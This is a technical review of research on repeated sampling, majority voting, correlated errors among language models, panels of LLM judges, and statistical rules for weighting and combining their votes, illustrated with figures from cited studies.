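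Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled two small models 64 times on each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because a question that a model gets right 5% of the time can lose at most 5 points, while one that it gets right 40% of the time can gain up to 60.

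Agreement among the samples was a poor guide to which questions voting would harm. On the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, the winning answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama, it was right 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where its samples agreed least. Bahuguna found no explanation for this, and larger models may behave differently.

### Two ceilings

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, distinguish two limits on repeated sampling. The *modal ceiling* is the share of items for which the model's most common answer is right, and the accuracy of a vote approaches it as samples accumulate. The *correlation ceiling* applies to estimating a model's average accuracy on a kind of question. It limits the effective number of votes to 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between samples on the same item.

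They measured both on published logs. One set, from Brown and colleagues, has 10,000 samples per problem. Another, which the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024, has 256 samples for each of 500 MATH problems in each of five sessions.

| Model and test | One sample right | Coverage | Vote right | ρ across items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 77% | 100% | 87% | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 93% | 100% | 97% | 0.41 |
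| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 27% | 98% | not measured | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 48% | 98% | not measured | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 27% | 88% | 45% | 0.40 |

In the last row, the vote's accuracy levelled off at about 64 samples, and the remaining 192 changed it little. The small model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the vote was right on 45%, because on many of the others the wrong answers differed from one another and the right answer still got the most votes.

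With ρ between 0.4 and 0.6, the correlation ceiling is so low that any number of samples on one problem provides only about as much information about average accuracy as two answers to different problems. In the MATH-500 log, one sample per problem would estimate the model's accuracy on problems of this kind with a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points. Using all 256 samples per problem from one session would lower that only to 1.3, so a tester with a fixed budget should add problems. The ceiling does not apply if the tester cares only about these 500 problems, in which case 256 samples per problem bring the standard error down to about 0.1 points.

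### Independent on one item, correlated across items

Bay and Yearick also found evidence that each sample is a fresh draw, although a correlation of 0.4 or more seems to contradict this. Across the five sessions, each problem's success rate varied hardly more than it would by chance, which gave a within-item correlation of 0.0007.

Both figures are right because samples can be independent given the item and still correlated across items, as in Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model. In the equal mix of items with rates 0.8 and 0.4, a correct first sample raises the chance that the second is correct from 0.6 to 0.667, so ρ is about 0.17. If the item's rate is known to be 0.4, that chance stays at 0.4 whatever the first result.

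The vote that chooses an answer to one item depends only on that item's own answer probabilities, so ρ across items does not limit it.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether independent sampling is enough to explain why a model's samples agree on wrong answers. For each question, they used some runs to estimate how often the model gave each answer, simulated independent samples at those rates, and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in a held-out run. For five recent open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, the simulation matched the real agreement to within 6%. For older GPT-4.1 models, it accounted for 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME, an American maths contest. The remainder may arise because many people collected the GPT-4.1 data using their own prompts.

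Their study also shows that a forecast of the vote's error rate can be far too low if it ignores differences in difficulty between questions. In four GPQA tests with GPT-4.1 models, the vote was wrong in 42% to 60% of runs. A calculation that gave every question the same average success rate predicted errors in at most 0.6% of runs in three tests and 8.8% in the fourth.

### Different strategies for different samples

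One possible remedy for a model that keeps making the same mistake is to tell it to approach the problem in several ways. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Entrants had five hours on a single graphics processor. Nitarach's system drew eight samples per problem from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, at temperature 1.0, and chose an answer by a vote weighted somewhat toward more confident samples.

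The original prompt was to work step by step, with planning and checking. Three alternatives were to try small cases first, to work backwards from the constraints, and to classify the problem and recall a standard technique.

| Prompts for the eight samples | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|
| All original | 39.3 (mean of 21 runs) |
| 5 original, 1 of each alternative | 40 |
| 3 original, 2 small cases, 2 backwards, 1 classify | 40 |
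| 2 of each | 38 |
| All small cases | 37 |
| All backwards | 39 |
| All classify | 36 |

Nitarach's experiment shows no detectable gain from more diversity, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that more diversity makes performance worse. Each mix ran only once, and the runs with the original prompt had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so all three mixes' scores are within the range of chance.

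Nitarach gives two plausible reasons for this. Sampling at temperature 1.0 already produces varied lines of reasoning, and the alternative prompts were weaker when used alone. A further argument, that the samples' errors were already negatively correlated, is unsound because its formula gives −1/(n − 1) for any n votes that include both right and wrong ones, so the result would have been negative on any data.

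Bay and Yearick found near-zero correlation within items, which is better evidence that there was little correlation left to remove. When samples are already independent given the item, a new prompt can help only by changing the probabilities of the answers. Sampling from a mix of prompts is in effect sampling from the average of their answer distributions. It corrects a vote only where the right answer is the most likely one under that average but not under the original prompt.

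Changing the model had a much larger effect. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 with eight samples. With 32 samples it scored 26, because the time limit left less time for each attempt and single-attempt accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.52.

Li and Li found a case where variety did help. They asked Qwen3.5-4B to sort lists of 16 words, shuffling the list into a new order for each of 16 samples. The accuracy of a single sample hardly changed, but the accuracy of the vote rose from 57.4% to 78.5%. The vote improved because shuffling made the errors more varied, and the chance that two samples gave the same wrong answer fell from 9.1% to 3.7%. Shuffling gave no clear benefit on new questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Accuracy on 768 of them changed by 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

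### When repeated sampling pays

When answers can't be checked, repeated sampling helps if the most frequent answer is usually right but a single sample often isn't. A team can test whether this holds by sampling each of its labelled items a few dozen times and counting how often the most frequent answer is correct. If that share is barely above the accuracy of one sample, a larger vote will improve accuracy little.

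With a reliable checker, one correct sample is enough, so selection accuracy rises with coverage. Brown and colleagues used each project's own tests to check AI-written fixes for the software issues in SWE-bench Lite. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. Five attempts from DeepSeek cost about a fifth as much as one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved more issues, 29.6% against 26.7%. In formal mathematics, the proof checker Lean can check samples in the same way, and it is far stricter than a set of tests.

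Tests can reject correct code and accept wrong code. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset itself lists as correct. When a model makes many attempts, accepting wrong code is the greater danger. If 1% of a model's patches are right, and the tests accept all of those and 2% of the wrong ones, only about a third of the passing patches are right. Drawing more samples produces more passing patches but doesn't raise that share.

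A partial check can still improve a vote. In the word-sorting task, a program can discard any answer that doesn't contain exactly the words in the question, without having the correct order to compare against. On 384 new lists, discarding those answers raised the accuracy of the shuffled vote from 74.2% to 92.2% and never turned a right result into a wrong one.

When no program can check an answer, another model call may be able to check it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares methods for judging written proofs with gpt-oss-120b, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of the valid ones. On 108 solutions to Putnam university contest problems, a vote of 16 judgments caught 38.4% of the invalid proofs. A verifier called OSVerify, in which one component proposes errors and another validates them, caught 70.4%. It also beat voting when both used the same number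 of tokens.

Counting matching answers doesn't work for long proofs, because no two samples are likely to match. The system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) generates many proofs of each olympiad problem and has a panel of three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron model score and criticize them. It then revises up to 16 of the best and repeats the process until the panel unanimously accepts a proof or the budget runs out.

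## Panels of different models

When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, drawing more samples from it won't correct the vote. A different model might favour the right answer, which is the main reason to use a *panel*, a set of different sources that judge the same items. But in experiments from 2025 and 2026, models from different companies shared many of their mistakes, and panels of 9 to 32 models were often worth only two or three independent votes. Such a panel can still beat a single model, depending on how much better its best member is than the rest.

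### Measuring shared errors

The most common measure is the error correlation ρ, which compares two models' right-or-wrong records. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that links it to joint mistakes. If the models have error rates e₁ and e₂, then

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Suppose two models have error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both models are wrong on 0.5% of items. They can both be wrong on at most 5% of items, which happens when the weaker model repeats every mistake the stronger one makes. Even then, the correlation between their errors, ρ, is only 0.69, because it can reach 1 only if both models have the same error rate.

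The error correlation doesn't depend on which wrong answer each model gives. This matters when there are several options, because wrong votes can be split among different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions they both get wrong. With four options, models that erred at random would agree on a third of these questions. But this measure doesn't show how often both models are wrong.

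Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the two kinds of information in a measure called CAPA. It compares how often two models give the same answer with how often they would do so by chance, given their accuracies p₁ and p₂. With m options per question,

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

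Two models with accuracy 0.7 on four-option questions would agree 52% of the time by chance. If they agree on 76% of questions, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A value of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models would.

When a model reports a probability for each option, CAPA uses these probabilities instead of the final answers. Observed agreement is then the chance that the two models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Because these draws would be independent, even two copies of the same model have a CAPA of 0 if the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on every two-option question.

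These measures all describe pairs of models. Simulating a panel with independent votes shows how much shared errors reduce the whole panel's accuracy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, recorded how often each model gave each answer, then simulated each model's votes independently at those rates. The loss from dependence is the simulated majority's accuracy minus the real majority's.

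All of this requires labelled items, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without them. They ask models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both claims, they share a mistake, whichever claim is true. In tests with 15 open-weight models, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because these look the same as correct answers.

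For homogeneous juries, ρ predicts a panel's accuracy very well. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that, on two tests of AI judges, predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points. Predictions that accounted for ρ, using the same Beta mixture as the three-vote formula, were typically off by less than 1 point.

Large mixed panels are harder to predict, because pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the members fail together. That rate limits the accuracy of any vote, since voting can't produce a correct answer that no member gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 67 models on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. The Gaussian model with the measured latent correlation of 0.78 predicts 2.1%. Mistakenly using the error correlation of 0.53 instead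 lowers the prediction to 0.16%.

### Accurate models make similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues analysed the answers of 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Each model had answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on Hugging Face, compared with 13% by chance, and 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% by chance.

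When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate overall. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. For two models one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure was about 74%. Sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face questions, accuracy had a smaller effect, and sharing a developer or a base architecture added 7 or 8 points each.

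Some pairs of models were almost identical for no known reason. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of those.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group that came from other developers. On both tests, mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to be the main explanation.

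Faults in the tests could explain part of the trend. If a question's official answer is wrong, every model that answers correctly will be marked as making the same error. Ambiguous questions can have a similar effect. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, and all 15 missed the same five. One of the five relied on a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine. The correct option for the other two was "both" or "none", which models tend to avoid, so these look like real shared errors.

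Similar judgments from different models can matter even when nobody combines them. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

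### Does a different developer help?

Choosing models from different developers usually lowers the correlation between their errors, but often only slightly. The table compares pairs from the same model family with pairs from different families. The first row is from Kohli's panel and the second from *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that used AI judges to check product labels for online shops. The last two rows are from a smaller pool of models that Chen also tested.

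| Panel and task | ρ, same family | ρ, different families |
|---|---|---|
| 9 judges, language inference | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 21 judge configurations, product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 15 models, mix of standard tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 15 models, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Even at the lowest of these values, 0.34, a panel can't be worth more than 1/0.34, or about 2.9, effective votes.

In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different families. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family reduced the panel from nine judges to seven and its effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

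A lower correlation is also of little use if the new model makes more mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a model's internal activity and predict whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

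The formula for joint mistakes shows how lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of lower correlation. If both models accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, they jointly accept 9.8%. If ρ is 0.26, this falls to 8.2%. But if the less correlated models each accept 23% of false claims, they jointly accept 9.9%, about the same as the more correlated pair.

Manrique and colleagues found that the models in their legal test grouped by ability more than by company, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They grouped the models by how often the models' answers matched. This is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it may seem, because two accurate models will often match when both are right.

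### When one model judges or trains another

Shared mistakes also distort the scores models give each other. If a judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it marks that answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer wrong.

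Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges graded free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy. A team therefore can't remove this bias just by barring a model from judging its own answers.

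Differences between models are also useful in training. In *weak-to-strong training*, a larger model learns from labels that a smaller one produced. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Training raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the 79.2% average of their smaller teachers. The gain was greater where teacher and student had made less similar mistakes. Adjusted for the difference in accuracy between the two, the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.35. Goel and colleagues caution that these results don't prove that similarity affects the gain, because they didn't vary it directly.

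### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli's study measures how much accuracy a panel loses when its judges make the same errors. Nine judges from seven model families answered 1,000 items from each of three collections. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more likely of two explanations for an event. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, which has its own answer key, the judge picks the better of two AI responses.

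| Test | Best judge | Majority of nine | Simulated independent panel | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On the three collections with human labels, the real panel was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the simulated one. The real panel beat its best judge only on MNLI, by 0.2 points. The first five judges supplied about 90% of the effective votes. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors resembled those of two other judges, raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points.

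Unanimous votes were also less reliable than they would be with independent judges. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Independent judges of the same accuracy would be right about 99.98% of the time when unanimous. Agreement was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items that split the panel.

Kohli tried several ways of making the judges less alike on MNLI. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 all left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the accuracy of the majority vote to 69.2%. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised accuracy only to 72.2%.

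Kohli's simulation used disagreement among the human annotators as a measure of item difficulty. Dividing the items into three groups by this measure explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of how difficult an item is for models, so differences in difficulty, as Eckhardt and Lee define it, could still account for all of the correlation. The panel's accuracy is the same whether the correlation comes from difficulty or from something else.

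Some of the "errors" are also matters of opinion. All nine judges missed 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the correlation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. By a rough estimate that treats people as interchangeable, ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on these collections.

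Other panels have given similar numbers. Across three datasets of rated AI responses, *RoPoLL* (2026) found average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the scores of 13 judges. Correlations this high would limit a panel of any size to between 1.4 and 2.0 effective votes.

### Thirty-two judges and three ways to count them

The effective number of votes depends on what counts as an error. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say a pair of sentences is neutral, 30 say the first sentence implies the second, and 10 say the two contradict each other. If the majority answer counts as correct, a judge that answers "implies" and one that answers "contradiction" are equally wrong, even though three times as many people chose "implies".

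In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) compared judges with the full split of human opinion. They gave 32 newer models from ten developers 1,000 items from each of Kohli's three human-labelled collections, and calculated the panel's size in three ways.

| What the count matches | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong errors, as in Kohli's study | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
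| Distance from the human split | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Variety of the judges' deviations from the human split | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The middle row gives the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would match the human split as closely as the panel's do. On MNLI, the average squared distance from the split is about 0.454 for one person's answer and falls to 0.454/m for m people. The panel's distance was 0.197, so the panel did as well as 2.3 people. Doubling the panel to 64 similar judges would raise the equivalent number of people by only 0.04 to 0.12, depending on the collection.

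The bottom row uses almost the same formula as the effective number of votes, but replaces ρ with the average *squared* similarity between two judges' deviations from the human split. Squaring makes moderate similarities count for much less (0.4 becomes 0.16). On MNLI, squaring the error correlations raised the count from 1.97 to 3.54, and measuring deviations from the human split raised it to about 4.2. A high count of this kind shows only that the judges deviate in different ways, and they may all still be far from human opinion.

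The top row is most relevant to a team that wants one verdict per item, and the middle row to a team that wants to know how people's opinions divide.

Newer models didn't make the panel more independent. The top row implies average error correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 among Kohli's nine judges. Part of the increase may be because the larger panel includes several versions of the same models, such as four from Moonshot's Kimi series.

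### When a panel beats its best member

A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be better than its members. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* were worth about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel outperformed every one of them.

An early and influential paper, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), also favoured panels. In it, three small models from Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI voted on whether answers to factual questions were correct. The panel agreed with human graders more than GPT-4 did, and cost less than a seventh as much. But GPT-4 was a weak baseline on this task. On one question set, telling it not to overthink removed most of its disadvantage.

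The gap between the best panel member and the average one explains the two studies' conflicting results better than Kohli's account does. Kohli says that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, but they also reported each member's results, and the panel beat all three members on two of the three question sets. The table shows accuracy for Kohli's panel and the Colombian law test. For the three question sets, it shows Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human graders beyond chance.

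| Panel and test | Average member | Panel | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 small judges, Natural Questions | 0.736 | 0.763 | 0.749 |
| 3 small judges, TriviaQA | 0.885 | 0.906 | 0.902 |
| 3 small judges, HotpotQA | 0.840 | 0.867 | 0.873 |
| 9 judges, MNLI | 0.675 | 0.720 | 0.718 |
| 15 models, Colombian law | 0.746 | 0.843 | 0.905 |

The panel beat its average member every time. With the three small judges, its lead over the average stayed between 0.02 and 0.03. It scored below the best member only on HotpotQA, where that member was furthest ahead of the average. In the Colombian test, voting scored almost 10 points above the average model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16 points above it.

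Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help because the models' errors are correlated. When several models missed a question, they did choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But the majority was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models, so majority voting would have been a good choice for anyone who didn't know which models were best.

They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answer. That inference is too strong, because with four options per question, at least one of fifteen people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. Questions without answer options better show what a group can answer. When Chen removed the options from a set of graduate-level science questions, all the models tested failed on the same 12.7% of them.

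The best model can change with the task, so a team may not know in advance which one to use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was Kohli's best judge on SNLI, but a team that then used it on MNLI would have been right 68.3% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the panel. Kohli picks the best single judge after seeing the answers, so the comparison somewhat favours that judge over the panel.

Among panels whose members are equally capable, more diverse ones tend to do better, but usually not by much. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares 200 panels chosen for diversity with others of matched ability. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests and more right answers on nine. On MMLU-Pro, their majority answer was right on 83.9% of questions, compared with 83.1% for the other panels. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test,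 the diverse panels gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 1.2 fewer right ones. They more often failed to reach a majority, which is an advantage if a person can take the undecided questions.

Diversity can make up for lower accuracy. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and tried replacing one or two members. The best replacements raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.7 to 2.7 points, although none of the new members ranked higher than 11th in individual accuracy. These gains may be smaller on new items, because the study used the same items to choose and test the panels.

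### Averaging numerical estimates

Averaging numbers tolerates errors better than voting does, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. If a person weighs 180 pounds and two models guess 160 and 210, the average guess is only 5 pounds off. The squared error of an average is never larger than the average squared error of the guesses, but a majority vote can be wrong more often than its voters are on average.

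In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate people's weights, the weights of small objects and the prices of products from photographs, with 100 images of each kind. The median of the three estimates worked better than the mean, because one wild guess can distort a mean. The median was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses. Sampling the models repeatedly at higher temperatures brought no significant further improvement.

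The middle one of three guesses can never be the furthest from the truth, so it is only a modest result for a median to beat most individual guesses. A single model sometimes had a lower error than the median, but no model was the best on every task.

Telling the models the product's title reduced the average error of their median price estimate from 88% of the true price to 45%.

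## Weighting the votes

A majority vote and a median treat every source alike, even when one has been right far more often than the rest. Weights can correct this. If the sources' errors are independent, the best weights depend only on each source's accuracy. Otherwise, they also depend on the correlations between errors, which are harder to estimate.

### The log-odds weight

Suppose good and bad patches are equally common and a reviewer with accuracy p judges both kinds equally well. By Bayes' rule, a vote to reject multiplies the odds that the patch is bad by p/(1 − p), and a vote to accept divides them by the same number. If errors are independent, the factors from different reviewers multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each reviewer's vote counts for

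w = ln(p / (1 − p))

with a plus sign for reject and a minus sign for accept. The team rejects the patch if the total is above zero. No other rule that uses the same votes is right more often, because this one always picks the more probable answer. Nitzan and Paroush studied the problem in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman published the same rule in 1984.

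If three reviewers have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, their weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The two weaker reviewers have a combined weight of 1.69, so they can't overrule the best one even when they agree. The best reviewer should therefore decide alone, and will be right 90% of the time. A plain majority vote would be right 86.8% of the time (0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.49). Adding another reviewer with an accuracy of 0.7 changes this, because the three weaker reviewers then have a combined weight of 2.54. If they overrule the best reviewer only when all three disagree with that person, accuracy rises to 91.0%.

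A plain majority is still the best rule if the least accurate members who could form a majority have more total weight than the rest. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* covers when this happens and when a plain majority of only the most accurate members is best. In a group of three where two reviewers each have an accuracy of 0.7, the third should decide alone if their own accuracy is above 0.845.

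Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the weight to questions with K options:

w = ln((K − 1)p / (1 − p))

With four options, the best of the three reviewers should decide alone only if its accuracy is above 0.942. Two independent reviewers seldom pick the same wrong option when there are three wrong ones, so their agreement is stronger evidence than it would be with two options. The formula assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be picked. Shuffling the options makes this true of the labels A to D, but two models can still pick the same plausible wrong answer.

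In practice, it also matters how common bad patches are and whether a reviewer judges good and bad patches equally well. If only one patch in ten is bad, the odds that a patch is bad start at 1 to 9, and a rejection from a reviewer with accuracy 0.9 only brings them to even. A reviewer who rejects 95% of bad patches but also 30% of good ones multiplies the odds by about 3 with a rejection and divides them by 14 with an acceptance.

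### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose reviewers A and B are the same model and always give the same answer, with an accuracy of 0.7. Reviewer C is independent and has an accuracy of 0.8. Log-odds weighting gives A and B a combined weight of 1.69 and C a weight of 1.39, so the verdict always follows the duplicated model and is right 70% of the time. Counting the model once reduces its weight to 0.85. The verdict then follows C, and accuracy rises to 80%. Double counting also inflates confidence. When all three agree, the formula that assumes independence puts the probability that they are right at 95.6%, but the correct figure is 90.3%.

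Most sources overlap only partly. Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, gives a rule for experts who state probabilities. Convert each probability to log-odds and call the list of these scores x. Assume that the scores are jointly normal, with means μ when the patch is bad and −μ when it is good. The covariance matrix Σ, which is the same in both cases, holds the variance of each score and the covariance of each pair. If good and bad patches are equally common, the log-odds that the patch is bad are

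−½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) + ½(x + μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x + μ) = 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x

The squared terms cancel, which leaves a weighted sum with weights

w = 2Σ⁻¹μ

If N experts are equally good and every pair of scores has correlation r, each expert gets the weight they would have alone, divided by 1 + (N − 1)r. The effective number of votes uses the same discount, but there r is the correlation between right-or-wrong records rather than scores. Suppose two well-calibrated experts put the chance of a bug at 70% and 80%. The combined probability is 90% if their scores are independent, but 76%, close to a simple average, if r is 0.95.

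The best weight for a useful source can be negative. Suppose A's score has a mean of 1 and B's a mean of 0.5, both with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8. A alone is right 84.1% of the time, and B alone 69.1%. Adding their scores gives 78.5% accuracy. The covariance formula gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of -0.5, which raises accuracy to 86.8%. B might react mostly to messy formatting, which also sways A. A harsh score from B then suggests that A's score is too harsh, and subtracting part of B's score removes some of their shared error.

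### When agreement between two judges is evidence

A weighted sum gives each judge's vote a fixed effect, whatever the others say. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, allow the effect of a vote to depend on the other votes. They borrow the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j votes for class 1, and 0 otherwise. When the truth is y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

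exp(Σ hⱼ(y)Jⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖ(y)JⱼJₖ)

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The numbers h set how readily each judge votes for class 1, and the *coupling* W sets how strongly two judges tend to do so together. Dividing the probability for y = 1 by the one for y = 0 and taking logarithms gives

constant + Σ [hⱼ(1) − hⱼ(0)]Jⱼ + Σ [Wⱼₖ(1) − Wⱼₖ(0)]JⱼJₖ

If the couplings are the same for both classes, the pair terms cancel and the best rule is again a weighted vote. If they differ, the best rule also depends on which pairs of judges agree. In an example from a conference poster by Balasubramanian and colleagues, judges 2 and 3 tend to agree when the truth is class 0 and to disagree when it is class 1. If both vote for class 1 and judge 1 votes for class 0, the majority favours class 1, but the agreement between judges 2 and 3 is evidence for class 0.

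In an extreme case, each judge votes for class 1 half the time whatever the truth is, so a single vote carries no information. But the judges tend to vote alike when the truth is class 1 and split more evenly when it is class 0, so a lopsided result in either direction indicates class 1. With enough judges, a rule that uses pairs of votes is almost always right, while a rule that assumes independence can only guess the more common class.

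Negative weights appear here too. In a three-judge example with equal couplings, judge 2 votes for class 1 on 38% of class 1 items and only 3% of class 0 items, yet its vote for class 1 has a weight of −2.1. For one set of votes, the probability of class 1 is 3.8%, but assuming independence gives 96.8%. That set of votes would occur on about one item in 400, so the example shows how wrong a single verdict can be but doesn't measure how much accuracy a team would lose.

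Balasubramanian and colleagues measured large gains in tests where ten AI judges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek decided whether passages answered a question, whether comments were toxic and whether summaries were accurate. The researchers fitted the models to the votes alone and used the correct answers only to score the results.

| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
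| Equal weights | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weights that assume independence | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
| Ising, same couplings for both classes | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Ising, separate couplings | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

Ten judges form 45 pairs, so fitting separate couplings for each of the two classes requires 90 numbers. Separate couplings helped on relevance and toxicity, which had 2,500 and 3,000 items to learn from, but not on summaries, which had 1,000. Yet coupling differed most between classes on summaries, where the judges were nearly independent on bad ones and strongly coupled on good ones. The comparison leaves out the best single judge, which usually beat the panel in Kohli's study.

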